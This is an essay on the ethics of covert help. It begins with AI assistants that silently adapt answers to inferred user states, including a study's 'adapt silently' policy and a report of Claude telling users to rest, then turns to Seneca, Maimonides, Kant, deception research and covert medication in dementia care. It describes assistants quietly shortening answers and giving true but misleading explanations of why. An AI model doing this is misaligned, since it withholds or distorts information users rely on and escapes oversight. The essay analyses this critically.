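# The ethics of covert help and of AI systems that adapt to users without saying so

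## Covert help, deception and transparency: the basic ideas

Covert help is help that the recipient does not know about, does not see as help, or cannot trace to the person who gave it. Parents, nurses, teachers and friends give it all the time, and software designers build it into games and default settings. Philosophers approach it through the ethics of lying, manipulation and paternalism, and psychologists have studied how it affects recipients. It is now a practical matter for companies that run AI assistants, because an assistant can make a guess about the user and adapt its answers accordingly without mentioning either.

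Suppose someone sends an assistant messages full of typing errors at two in the morning about a rejected insurance claim. The assistant infers from the errors and the late hour that the user is exhausted, so it replies in five plain sentences. At noon it would have set out three grounds for an appeal and the weak point of each. It doesn't tell the user that it has shortened and simplified its answer. If the guess is right, the user gets something a tired person can read. But the user may instead be a nurse halfway through a night shift, have dyslexia, or be typing on a cracked phone. They would then get less than they wanted and have no obvious way of finding out.

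In silent adaptation, an AI system changes its behaviour towards a user because of something it has inferred about that user, and nobody tells the user. This depends on a user model, the system's stored or internal picture of who the user is and what the user needs. It sometimes also involves a router, software that decides which of several AI models answers a given message, so that a user who seems distressed gets a different model and not just a different tone. Inferring a user's state requires no special equipment. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 estimated users' states from their text alone, without asking how they felt.

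The nearest real counterpart to the exhausted user comes from Area 2 AI Corporation, which develops signals of this kind. In *PresenceBench*, Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a short block of text that described the user's supposed readiness, focus and steadiness as percentages. The lowest of their nine states put all three at around 20 percent. The researchers made up these states and assigned them to scenarios, rather than measuring them in real users. In one version they added a policy instructing the model to "adapt silently", to volunteer no scores or labels, and to describe the signal only if the user asked directly. Human raters tended to prefer the adapted answers to each model's ordinary ones, though only three of the eight comparisons clearly beat chance.

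The more interesting comparison was between answers fitted to the correct state and answers fitted to a wrong one supplied in the same format. Raters did not reliably prefer the answers fitted to the correct state. Each comparison had about thirty pairs per model, so this result cannot show that a correct guess is useless, and Arroyo Gallego and colleagues do not say that it does. But people may have liked the answers simply because the model was instructed to adapt, in which case the private guess about their condition added nothing.

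### Invisible support

Psychologists use a narrower term than covert help. Invisible support is support that the recipient does not notice or does not interpret as support, and those are its two forms. A man does the household accounts before his wife gets home and never mentions it, so the act itself goes unnoticed. Or a woman who sees a colleague struggling with a difficult manager tells a story about how her sister handled one. The colleague hears every word and takes it for conversation. The exhausted user could be in either position, failing to notice that the answers have shrunk, or noticing and putting it down to the assistant's usual style. (An anonymous gift is covert help without being invisible support, since the recipient knows perfectly well that somebody has helped.)

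Covert help may work better than open help because knowing that one is being supported can itself be upsetting, as Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) proposed. Zee and Bolger later reviewed the possible mechanisms in *Visible and Invisible Social Support*. Open help implies that the recipient could not manage alone, which threatens their sense of competence. Even a slight hint seems to be enough, since *Dysfunctional Social Support*, which deals with help at work, describes people reacting to insinuations that nobody has put into words. Open help can also leave a feeling of debt, though that probably matters less when the helper is a program. And it draws attention back to the problem, as when a well-meant "try not to worry about tomorrow" reminds someone of tomorrow. These reasons all concern how the recipient feels at the time, and they don't settle whether the recipient would be content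 to learn of the help a month later.

### Silence, lies and the ground between

Much of the disagreement about covert help comes from using one word for several different acts. The mildest is silence. A dinner guest notices that the host has been crying and does not mention it. Nobody has asked, and the guest has not changed what the host believes. Withholding means keeping back information that the other person wants or would otherwise have come across. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the example of hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone will not read about a distant earthquake.

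The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan called hiding the newspaper "negative deception", because it stops a person from gaining a true belief. Mahon sets out the reply that ignorance differs from error. Someone who thinks the capital of Estonia is Riga is mistaken, unlike someone who has no idea what it is. The reply seems right, and the distinction matters a good deal for silent adaptation, because the user is always ignorant of something but only sometimes mistaken.

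Deception is intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief, whether by a statement, an act or a silence. Kant's example of a deceptive act was packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Letting a child go on believing in Santa Claus is deception by silence, though some definitions exclude omissions. Lying is narrower. On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement to someone, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. A husband who thinks his wife's new dress is ugly but tells her it looks good has lied, even if he meant to be kind.

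People can also deceive with true statements. In another of Mahon's examples, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers truthfully that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before. An assistant could do the same if the tired user asks why the answer is so short. The reply "Short answers are often clearer" would be true, but it would mislead the user about the cause as much as the false reply "no particular reason".

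We can often apply the word "intentionally" here without settling whether a language model intends anything, which people disagree about. Somebody at a company writes the instruction to adapt without saying so, and that person has intentions in the ordinary sense. We then need to find out what that person intends users to believe.

The philosopher Joseph Ellin, as quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, holds that deliberately withholding information is deception when the person left uninformed "is misled into drawing a false conclusion". Whether the answer in the insurance case is deceptive therefore depends on what the user concludes from its five sentences. A user who decides that there is only one ground for appeal now believes something false, partly because the answer looked even and confident, whereas a user who just finds it brief has only missed something. Whether an unnoticed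 kindness between friends can deceive in this way is also debatable.

Manipulation is influence that does not properly engage a person's own judgement, and philosophers dispute whether it must be hidden. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most accounts of it into three rough groups, which describe it as bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking them into a faulty belief or emotion, or putting them under pressure short of force. A familiar example is the guilt trip, as when a man who wants company at a party makes his friend feel bad about staying at home. Shortening an answer for readability is fairly far from manipulation, but leaving out the appeal so that the user will give up and go to bed would be much closer, because the assistant's designers would then be steering a decision by controlling the information the user has to reason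 with.

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices or beliefs for their own good without their consent. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the actor does it only because they believe it will benefit that person. One of his examples is a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, though he is unsure whether this meets the first condition. Acting without a person's knowledge meets the second condition, because people cannot consent to something they don't know is happening.

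Silent adaptation usually meets the second condition for that reason. Whether it meets the first depends on whether the user had a right to the missing information, since Dworkin treats withholding such information as a clear form of interference. Companies may have trouble with the third. When Arroyo Gallego and colleagues added their reply policy, the cost of answering single questions fell by 22 to 47 percent. A company that saves money each time it decides a customer is tired cannot easily show that it acted only for the customer's good.

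These categories overlap. A physician who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, when in fact he drowned slowly, has lied to her, deceived her (if she believes it) and acted paternalistically.

### Telling the user, and checking the helper

A helper who wants to be open can choose when to disclose its help. Standing disclosure means telling people in advance that a kind of help or influence is in use, without marking each instance. For example, a settings page might state that the assistant adjusts the length of its answers to signs of tiredness. Disclosure in the moment means telling the person each time ("It's late, so I've kept this short"). Disclosure on request means telling the person truthfully what was done if they ask. The policy in *PresenceBench* was disclosure on request. Its weakness is that it serves only people who already suspect something, and a well-made adaptation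 gives them little reason to.

Auditability means that someone other than the helper can find out afterwards what was done, to whom and why. It is separate from users' knowledge of the adaptation, and either can exist without the other. Some harms are visible only to someone who can compare many users. If the assistant regularly mistakes dyslexia for fatigue, each dyslexic user sees one short answer, and only someone with the records can see the pattern. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), a study of messages written to express personality traits, raises a related worry that effects that build up over many exchanges are harder to detect than a single bad decision. The worry is reasonable but so far has little evidence behind it, because the study's data come from single sessions.

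When help is silent, users, auditors and the public are less able to see, contest and check it. This loss is the transparency cost. Announcing the help makes it less effective, dignified or precise, and that loss is the disclosure cost.

*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, kept telling people to get some rest. Some users found this thoughtful. Others found it annoying, which is a drawback of disclosure, and one complained that it often happened at 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the habit "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it. The evidence is a collection of Reddit posts, and Claude may only have been repeating a phrase common in its training data. Still, users caught the mistake because Claude put it in words. If Claude had instead given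 less thorough answers because of the same wrong idea about the time, users probably wouldn't have known there was anything to complain about.

The exhausted user also cannot tell why an answer is short. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that realistic typing errors alone consistently make models perform worse, especially on tasks that require reasoning or writing out an answer. A poor reply at two in the morning might therefore be a deliberate kindness, a model's failure on misspelt input, or a company's effort to save money. Depending on the cause, the user would want to ask for the long version, retype the question, or complain.

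Covert help can still be useful, and disclosing it does not remove every objection. Participants in the user study of *Aura* (2026), a system that reads facial expressions through a webcam and adjusts its explanations, preferred it overall to two ordinary models and liked how concise it was. Yet its designers list as a limitation that acting on unspoken cues can feel "weird" to users, because it bypasses their say in the matter. It is mostly unknown how much disclosure would weaken an AI assistant's help. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* leaves open whether making such adaptation explicit would strengthen its effects or undermine them.

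### Four questions

Four questions bring out what matters morally in a case of covert help, whoever or whatever the helper is.

1. Does the recipient come to hold a false belief? This separates deception from mere silence. The belief need not be about the help itself. The insurance claimant may have no view at all about whether the assistant adapts to tired people, and still be wrong about how many grounds for appeal there are.

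2. Would the recipient accept the help on learning of it? The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a test for manipulation in 1980 that comes close to these first two questions: Noggle quotes him asking whether the interference is deceptive, and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the person. Putative means presumed, and the trouble is that the helper usually does the presuming. Asking people afterwards is better evidence.

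3. Can the recipient refuse or correct it? *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), on assistants that act without waiting for a request, recommends personalisation that users can understand and correct, as well as personalisation that is accurate. A user who types "give me the full version" has corrected the length of one answer. The guess that they are exhausted may still be there for the next one.

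4. Can anyone else check it? For the exhausted user this would take a record of the inference, the signs behind it and the change that followed, in a form that someone outside the company could examine. Without such a record the company itself could not say how many people it had treated as tired, or how often it was wrong.

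## Secret gifts and unnoticed help between people

Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in Athens in the third century BC, had a friend who was poor and ill and tried to hide both. The friend could not pay for necessities but was too ashamed to ask for money. Arcesilaus secretly put a bag of money under the friend's pillow, so that the friend would seem to have found it. Seneca tells the story with approval in *On Benefits*, a Roman treatise on giving and receiving from the first century AD, and says plainly that the person helped sometimes "must be deceived".

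Most covert help between people is less theatrical than Arcesilaus's. One partner pays the electricity bill and never mentions it, or gives advice as a story about a cousin. The motive is much the same, to help without making the other person feel helped, but the recipient is usually mistaken about far less.

### The case for keeping the giver unknown

Seneca distinguishes gifts that should be given publicly from those that should be given privately, a distinction he attributes to all writers on ethics. Honours such as military decorations should be public because they gain value as more people hear of them. Help with weakness, poverty or disgrace does nothing for the recipient's standing, so the giver should keep it between the two of them. Arcesilaus hid his help even from the recipient.

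An imaginary giver then objects repeatedly that he wants his friend to know. Seneca asks why, and replies that if the giver wants a return, he has made an investment, and if he wants recognition, he is looking for a debtor. Seneca also asks whether the giver would refuse to save a man's life in the dark. He does allow the giver to enjoy the recipient's pleasure where circumstances permit, and even to reveal himself later by giving so much more that the friend works out who sent the first bag. But Seneca thinks it better still if the friend never learns that he received anything.

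Seneca's stories about open help show why a giver might stay hidden. When a guardsman named Marius Nepos asked the emperor Tiberius to pay his debts, Tiberius demanded a list of the creditors, paid them, and wrote to tell Nepos so in insulting terms. Seneca thought Nepos had received no kindness. Another man, whom a friend of Caesar's had saved from execution, was reminded of it so often that he wanted to be handed back. A secret giver can't insult the receiver or keep reminding him of the gift. Secrecy also fits Seneca's rule that the giver should forget the gift at once, but it conflicts with the rest of the rule, that the receiver should never forget it, because he can't remember a gift he doesn't know about.

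The medieval jurist and philosopher Moses Maimonides (the Rambam) ranked eight degrees of charity, partly by their secrecy, in *Mishneh Torah, Laws of Gifts to the Poor*. Arcesilaus's gift comes closest to the third, in which the giver knows the recipient but the recipient does not know the giver. In the second, neither knows the other. Its example is an "anonymous fund" (as *Eight Levels of Charity* translates it) in the Temple in Jerusalem, where people gave in secret and the poor drew in secret. In the fourth, only the recipient knows who the other is. *Laws of Gifts to the Poor 10:10* describes rabbis who tied money in their scarves and let it drop behind them, so that the poor could pick it up without embarrassment. In the four lowest degrees, the giver gives openly, whether before the poor person asks, only after being asked, too little but with a pleasant face, or grudgingly. Sefaria's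 *Rambam Tzedakah Ladder* lists the last three.

This ranking supports Arcesilaus less than it first seems to, because Maimonides hides people's identities but not the fact of the gift, whereas the bag under the pillow hid the gift itself. A poor person who draws on the Temple fund or picks up a rabbi's coins knows that it is charity. Someone has to oversee the money when giver and recipient don't know who the other is, and Maimonides says that nobody should pay into a charity fund without knowing that the person in charge is trustworthy, wise and able to run it properly.

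Maimonides' highest degree of charity, which needs no secrecy, is a gift, a loan, a business partnership or a job that keeps someone from having to depend on others. An annotated translation, My Jewish Learning's *Maimonides’ Ladder of Tzedakah*, explains that a loan ranks above an outright gift because it does not shame the poor. An essay in the journal Sapir stresses the timing, since the text speaks of supporting a person before he falls and becomes needy. Someone helped through a partnership knows who put up the money but has no reason to feel ashamed, because he is now a partner. Maimonides seems to recommend secrecy when it is too late to keep a person from becoming needy.

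Immanuel Kant was concerned with the recipient's self-respect. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that a favour humbles the person who gets it, because it implies that his welfare depends on someone else's generosity. Part of the trouble, as Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, is that the duty to help gives nobody a right to compel it, so a poor man waiting for a kindness feels small in a way that a creditor collecting a debt need not. Kant therefore tells the giver to spare the recipient humiliation by acting as though the help were owed to him or were only a small service. A rich man should act as if the other's acceptance did him an honour. Better still, he should give in complete secrecy if he can.

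Kant was notoriously strict about lying, yet he suggests treating a gift as a debt, which looks like a pretence. He has a partial defence, because he doubts that help from the rich counts as generosity when they mostly owe their wealth to injustices that favoured them. If he is right, a rich giver who says "it was only what I owed you" may be close to the truth. This defence does not cover Arcesilaus, who made his gift of a bag of money look like a lucky find.

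### What unnoticed help looks like at home

Psychologists at the University of Minnesota filmed 85 couples to find out what invisible support looks like in conversation. One partner, picked at random, named a way they wanted to improve, such as managing their time better or being less cynical. The couple then talked about it alone for seven minutes. Eight observers watched the recordings and rated the other partner's help on seven-point scales.

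The observers worked from a description of invisible support, in which a partner plays down who is helping whom so that the exchange feels like a conversation between equals. The partner uses themselves or a third person as the example, and draws attention away from the other's limitations and from how upsetting the problem is. Visible support does the opposite. For someone who manages time badly, visible support might be "You need to plan your mornings", and invisible support might be "I only got through last winter because I stopped reading email before lunch."

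Recipients' anger and anxiety fell most, and their sense of competence rose most, when observers saw a lot of invisible practical help but the recipients reported receiving relatively little. Either condition alone had little effect. The results for reassurance and other emotional help were less consistent, and the benefit for anxiety appeared only in men.

"Relatively little" was still a moderate amount, though. On average, recipients rated the practical help they had received at about 5.5 out of 7, and the study's example of a less aware recipient was at about 4, the middle of the scale. Even less aware recipients had partly noticed their partner's help, so the study is poor evidence that help works best when it goes completely unnoticed. Recipients also rated the help and their mood in the same sitting, and those who felt better may have had less reason to think of the talk as help. Nor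 could the study test help with chores, because help that arrives before anyone needs it is hard to observe in a seven-minute conversation.

An experiment by Niall Bolger and David Amarel (2007) was closer to the case of the bag under the pillow. Students believed they were about to give a speech. A stranger, who was secretly working for the researchers, either told the student directly how to open and close a good talk or let the student overhear the same advice, phrased as a question to the experimenter. Students who overheard the advice reported the least distress. But this help required a small pretence, because the stranger did not really have a question, whereas telling a true story about a cousin requires none.

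### Does it deceive?

Covert help is deceptive if the recipient has a false belief and the helper intends them to have it. If the helper has merely kept quiet, they must also have owed the recipient disclosure. A helper can intend to deceive without planning to. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) gives the example of a husband who instantly denies an affair when his wife asks. He may work out only later that he was protecting her feelings and the marriage, but he still misled her on purpose. A partner who changes the subject to hide a kindness could also be misleading someone on purpose without having planned it.

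People leave nearly everything unsaid, so silence misleads only when someone relies on being told. If a doctor says nothing about a test result, the patient may take it for good news, since patients expect to hear about bad results. The patient would conclude nothing from the silence of the doctor's neighbour. Silence is deceptive when the silent person knows that the other relies on being told and uses this. What people rely on being told varies between relationships, so it is hard to say in general whether keeping quiet about a kindness deceives.

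Whether Arcesilaus deceived his friend depends on what the friend concluded. If the friend thought that some unknown person had left him the money, he was ignorant of the giver but not mistaken about anything. If he thought he had put the money there himself and forgotten it, he was mistaken. Arcesilaus wanted him to believe something like this, since the money was supposed to look found, and an honest man who thought it was a stranger's would presumably have looked for the owner. Whether Arcesilaus had a duty to speak matters much less here, because he did more than stay silent: he planted the money to create a false belief.

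His defenders could also argue that Arcesilaus manipulated his friend without deceiving him. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, holds that people can manipulate others into false beliefs without deceiving them, so deception is a narrower category than philosophers have usually thought. Arcesilaus might seem to fit this description, because he never told his friend anything and left him to draw his own conclusion. I doubt that he does, because he chose the hiding place to support one particular conclusion, much like Kant's man who packs a bag to suggest a holiday.

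Seneca was probably right, then, to call it deception, but it is less clear whether it harmed the friend. Fehige and Wessels argue in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* that a false belief can be part of a harm, not merely a cause of one. Many people want, for its own sake, not to be wrong about things. If getting what one wants is part of well-being, then giving such a person a false belief makes them worse off in that respect, even if they never find out and nothing else goes wrong. The friend may well have had this desire. But he also wanted nobody to see that he was poor, so badly that he went without necessities. An open gift would have gone against that desire, which seems to have been the stronger one.

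The partner's story about a cousin is an easier case. If it is true, the listener learns something useful. They may not realise that their partner meant it as advice, but people tell stories for many reasons, and listeners don't expect to be told which. The partner doesn't have to explain the reason unless the listener asks "Are you trying to tell me something?", when answering "No, it just came to mind" would be a lie. The partner should probably also explain it when they have a stake in the decision. For example, a man who would hate to move house and keeps telling his wife about people who regretted moving is covertly steering her. If the partner invented the cousin, they have lied from the start.

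Unnoticed chores may be the hardest kind of secret help to clear of deception, though they look the most innocent. Someone who never thinks about the electricity bill has no false belief about it, and one evening's dishes don't matter. Over several years, though, silent work can leave a partner with a wrong idea of how much work the household takes and who does it. That partner may then feel entitled to complain about doing more than their share, or decide that the couple could easily manage another child. The helper may not have intended any of this. But couples rely on each other for a roughly accurate picture of their shared life, so a helper who notices the mistake and keeps quiet, knowing that their partner is basing a decision on it, has started to deceive by omission.

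### Thanking, repaying and refusing

Even without deception, covert help leaves the recipient no way to respond. Seneca makes this complaint a few chapters after praising Arcesilaus, using a comparison between giving and a game of catch that he takes from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A good player throws gently to a beginner and hard to an expert, because the game needs both people to throw and catch. A good giver likewise enables the recipient to play their part. Someone who shows pleasure in receiving a gift has already repaid the first instalment, which a man asleep on a hidden bag of money cannot do.

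The recipient of a secret gift also cannot refuse it. Seneca thinks that people should choose their benefactors even more carefully than their creditors, because a kindness, unlike a loan, creates a tie that repayment does not end. Julius Graecinus turned down a large contribution to his public games from Fabius Persicus, a man he despised, and said that he would not have accepted even a glass of wine from him. Had Persicus paid in secret, Graecinus would have been using his money without knowing it. Arcesilaus himself once declined a large sum from a young man so that the son would not offend a miserly father, yet by giving in secret he left his own friend no chance to decline.

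Seneca's own rules provide the best reply to the objection about thanks and repayment. He holds that people incur no obligation by receiving what they had no power to refuse. He has tyrants and pirates in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a gift whose source the recipient cannot know. Arcesilaus's friend therefore owed nothing, and Arcesilaus, who gave up any claim to thanks, had no grounds for complaint. The friend did miss the pleasure of being grateful to someone who loved him, but that loss was modest compared with being unable to pay for food.

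Refusal is a more serious matter. The friend could have refused the money, but he didn't know it came from Arcesilaus, so he couldn't refuse it for that reason. Elsewhere in the book, Seneca offers a different standard, advising people to give what the recipient will later be glad to have received. The gift may well have met that standard, but Arcesilaus had to guess. His friend's secrecy showed that he hated others to know he was poor, but not that he would accept charity if nobody saw him take it.

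Couples can consent to covert help through the habits of their relationship. Over the years, each learns that the other pays bills early or disguises advice as anecdotes, and each has plenty of chances to object, usually by saying something like "Just tell me what you think." A person who knows the habit and lets it continue has accepted that kind of help without hearing about each instance. The consent doesn't extend to other kinds of help. A woman who is happy for her husband to deal with the electricity company has not agreed to his secretly telephoning her boss. She must also be able to withdraw her consent, and if she tells him to stop, he has to stop rather than hide the help better.

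Reciprocity makes this stronger. When either partner may be the helper next week, both share the benefits and drawbacks of the practice, and neither is in charge of the other. Reciprocity also partly restores repayment, since a person who has received many unnoticed kindnesses can do some in return without either partner keeping a tally. Each partner can test their conduct by asking whether they would be content to find the other doing the same to them. A man who secretly corrects his wife's job application but would be furious if she touched his fails this test.

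Reciprocity justifies covert help only if people actually swap roles, however. The Minnesota researchers chose the helper at random, so either partner could have been the helper for those seven minutes. In many households, one person is ill for years, controls the money, or notices what needs doing, and the help runs in one direction. Reciprocity then justifies very little, and the couple have to rely on consent. Reciprocity also does little to justify Arcesilaus's secret gift, because his friend had no spare money to give in return.

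### Care without a response

Care ethics begins from relationships of dependence rather than general rules. On this view, covert help lacks something even when the recipient would have agreed to it. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings says that two people are in a caring relation only if one cares for the other and the other recognises it. A kindness that the recipient never recognises is therefore incomplete, however much good it does. Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) divides care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and the recipient's response. The response is how a carer finds out whether the care met the need. Tronto also warns carers against relying on how they would feel in the other person's place, and wants them to consider that person's position as the person expresses it. Arcesilaus gave his friend no chance to respond, so if the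 friend had needed a doctor more than money, Arcesilaus might not have found out.

Noddings's condition applies to the relation rather than to each act, which leaves room for a reply. She counts a baby's smiles and wriggling as a response to care, although a baby cannot pick out individual acts and appreciate them. Similarly, a husband can recognise that his wife cares for him without knowing that she did the dishes last Tuesday. This reply does not cover an anonymous benefactor who has no other relationship with the recipient. Tronto's examples of a response include a piano that sounds good again after tuning, so a response in her sense does not require awareness of the helper. A helper can often see whether help has worked, as Arcesilaus could by checking whether his friend was eating.

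He could not tell by looking what his friend thought he needed, and the objection seems to me to hold here. How much it matters depends on how long the help lasts and how complicated the need is. A single bag of money carries little risk of being the wrong help, because money is useful for almost anything, but the risk would be much greater over ten years of discreetly managing someone's life.

Adam Cureton's *Offensive Beneficence* (2016) deals with a different injury. It examines how people can feel insulted by sincere help that benefits them, particularly disabled people, who often receive such help. A well-meaning helper may still treat the person as incapable or pitiable. Hiding the help avoids an embarrassing scene but doesn't change that assumption. Suppose that a manager quietly stops giving the most demanding clients to an employee who uses a wheelchair. If the manager had said "We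 thought it might be too much for you", the employee could have replied that it wasn't. Covert help of this kind can be worse than open help because the recipient has no chance to dispute the assumption behind it.

The best reply is that helpers can have better grounds than this. A woman who has watched her husband struggle with a tax form for an hour knows more about his need for help than the manager could conclude from seeing a wheelchair. Kant says that I can benefit another adult only according to that person's idea of happiness, not mine. Helpers who keep to this limit need to know the person, or to have asked at some point what sort of help that person likes. Reciprocity also helps, since it is hard to feel pitied by someone who lets you help them in return. But the husband may be plainly stuck and still prefer to finish the form himself. His wife would then be wrong to complete it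 after he had gone to bed, even with excellent evidence that he was stuck.

### How people judge kind deception

Most of these replies assume that recipients would accept the help if they learned of it. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption by telling people that someone has deceived them for their own good. People across societies value honesty highly, as Le and Chopik (2025) note in *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society*. But Levine and Schweitzer (2014) found in *Are Liars Ethical?* that people judged liars more ethical than truth-tellers when the lie earned the other person money.

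In ordinary life it is seldom so clear that a lie benefits anyone. Lupoli, working with Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg, therefore studied what they call paternalistic lies, in which the liar means to help but has to assume what the other person would want. In seven experiments with 2,260 participants in total, they compared these with lies that obviously benefit the other person. They also asked 90 other people for an example of a lie told to help someone, and 36 percent said the liar in their example had only assumed it would help.

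In five of the experiments, participants played a game with a Sender, whom they believed to be another person but who was a computer program. Only the Sender knew how a coin had landed, and it sent a message saying heads or tails. In the early versions, the participant then chose heads or tails, and the choice decided which of two prizes they could win. The researchers revealed only afterwards whether the message had been true and what the two prizes were. In the paternalistic version, the prizes were about equally attractive, for example an even chance of $1 or a one-in-four chance of $2.25, and the Sender could not know which one the participant would prefer. In the other version, the lie got the participant two lottery tickets instead of one. Participants then rated the Sender's moral character from 1 to 7.

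| Prizes and number of participants | Kind of lie | Sender who lied | Sender who told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 192 | Paternalistic | 3.62 | 4.94 |
| Gambles, 192 | Clear benefit | 4.54 | 3.99 |
| $10 today or $30 in three months, 534 | Paternalistic | 3.67 | 5.40 |
| $10 today or $30 in three months, 534 | Clear benefit | 4.70 | 4.50 |

People gave paternalistic liars much lower ratings both times. The small advantage for lies with a clear benefit fell just short of statistical significance with the gambles and well short with the delayed payments. Participants who received a paternalistic lie tended to doubt that the Sender meant well, feel that the Sender had violated their autonomy, and think the Sender had misjudged what they wanted. Each of these reactions was associated with a lower opinion of the Sender's character.

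A later experiment suggests that they were not just annoyed at getting the wrong prize. Lupoli and colleagues asked 223 people beforehand whether they would rather have $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Those who got the prize they preferred were more satisfied, but a lie lowered satisfaction by a similar amount whether or not it had brought them that prize. This counts against Seneca's hope that a good enough result will reconcile people to the method.

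Explaining oneself afterwards did not help much either. In an experiment with 528 people, some Senders added a note saying they were just trying to get the participant the outcome they thought he or she would want. The note improved ratings of the Senders' character. But participants could take away part of a $10 bonus the Sender might win, and with or without the note, they took more from liars ($1.97 on average) than from truth-tellers ($1.23).

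The game only partly resembles Arcesilaus's case. Its Senders knew nothing about the participants and told outright lies for no visible reason, whereas Arcesilaus knew his friend, who had no money, and said nothing false when he gave him some. Lupoli treats the two kinds of lie as ends of a continuum, and the bag of money surely belongs near the end where the benefit is clear. Steering a friend towards a safer career would belong near the other end, even if the friends knew each other just as well.

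Emma Levine's *Community Standards of Deception* (2022) examined more directly when people think deception is ethical, and found that they do when it prevents unnecessary harm. Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, explains that harm is unnecessary when the truth would hurt someone now and have little value to them later. In one scenario, an employee asks a manager about the company's reorganisation on a Friday afternoon, and the manager knows that the employee will lose their job within the month. Just under 23 percent of participants thought it acceptable for the manager to lie. The figure rose to 52 percent when the employee was getting married the next day.

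Levine identified eight situations in which most people accepted a lie. They accepted lies to someone who was emotionally fragile, close to death, or likely to be confused by the truth. They also accepted lies that let someone save face in public or concentrate on something important, and lies about matters that were trivial, subjective, or beyond the person's control. One participant wanted friends to be honest about an outfit while there was still time to change at home, and to lie once they were all at the bar. People gave much the same answers whether they imagined themselves as the liar, the person lied to, or an onlooker.

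Levine's standard distinguishes between the domestic cases. Advice disguised as a story gives the listener everything they could learn from and hides only the helper's role. Someone who secretly does chores for years hides something their partner could have acted on. A friend who praises a hopeless business plan does worse than either, because the truth would hurt briefly and save a lot of money.

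There is also some evidence for consent through a relationship. Lupoli and colleagues asked 388 people to imagine that a friend, a colleague or a doctor had lied to them. In one story, a friend named Jill recommends the salad as her favourite dish, though her favourite is the double cheeseburger. Half of the participants read that they had talked with Jill about wanting to lose weight, and the others read that the subject had never come up. Across the three stories, people rated the liar's character at 3.99 out of 7 when the liar didn't know their wishes and at 4.54 when the liar did. Their expected happiness and gratitude rose from 2.83 to 3.81, still below the middle of the scale. Participants may have noticed that talking to Jill about losing weight isn't the same as giving her permission to lie about it. In Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine says that people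 welcome deception when they have already told the liar that they want it, and otherwise prefer the truth if there is any doubt about which is better.

Levine says that a lie which spares someone needless pain can increase trust in the liar's goodwill while damaging trust in the liar's word. If Arcesilaus's friend had found out, he would have had good reason to turn to Arcesilaus the next time he was in trouble, but he might also have wondered, whenever he had a piece of luck, whether someone had secretly arranged it.

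## Medicine hidden in food

Carers sometimes give medicine in secret to people with advanced dementia, usually by crushing a tablet into food. Unlike couples who help each other covertly, these carers often can't rely on what the person has let them do before, because the person may no longer understand what they would be agreeing to. The person believes the food is ordinary, so the carer has deceived them by an act, as Arcesilaus did with the bag of money. Unlike Arcesilaus's friend, who hadn't turned the money down, most people given medicine this way have refused it.

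Covert medication means giving someone a medicine in disguise, without their knowledge or consent. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Covert administration of medicines*, a guide for health staff, also counts sticking a medicated patch on someone who doesn't notice, or giving a drug through a feeding tube, as covert. It does not count mixing medicine into food to help someone who has trouble swallowing.

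Carers hide medicine in food because the alternatives, going without it or being held down and injected, can be worse. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College London NHS Trust v FG* describes a man in pain who objected to treatment, though without it he would have had to give up fishing and chopping wood. The judge approved a plan that included hidden sedatives, accepting that in exceptional circumstances this is "better than forced chemical injection under restraint".

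In England, whether medicine may be hidden in a person's food depends on their capacity, which under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is the ability to make a particular decision. A person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Someone may be able to choose their clothes but not their medicines, and may lose the ability and later regain it.

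### The case of AG

In October 2014 a council's memory team became worried about a 92-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, known in court papers as AG. She was living in squalor with no food in the house. After a fall she went to hospital, where she refused respite care. Staff assessed her as unable to decide about her care, and she went to live in a care home. The council authorised her confinement there for twelve months, the longest period allowed under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, a procedure for approving detention in care homes and hospitals of adults who lack capacity.

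AG usually refused her tablets, so staff gave them to her covertly. According to *AG (by her litigation friend the Official Solicitor) v BMBC & SNH* (2017), a summary by CASCAIDr, an advice organisation for adult social care, one of the first medicines was thyroxine, a thyroid hormone without which she risked severe illness. Another was promethazine, which has a sedative effect. In February 2015 her GP prescribed diazepam, a stronger sedative, and staff gave her that covertly too.

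The home's manager had told a social worker and the best-interests assessor, who advises the council on whether a confinement is good for the person. The assessor thought the hidden medicines were irrelevant to the authorisation and proposed neither conditions nor a review. Nobody seems to have told the council about the diazepam, and nobody told AG's official representative, who could have asked for a review. In July 2015 AG's side challenged the authorisation in the Court of Protection, which handles decisions for people who lack capacity, hoping for trips out and perhaps a return home. The covert medication in her care plan came to light only because of that case.

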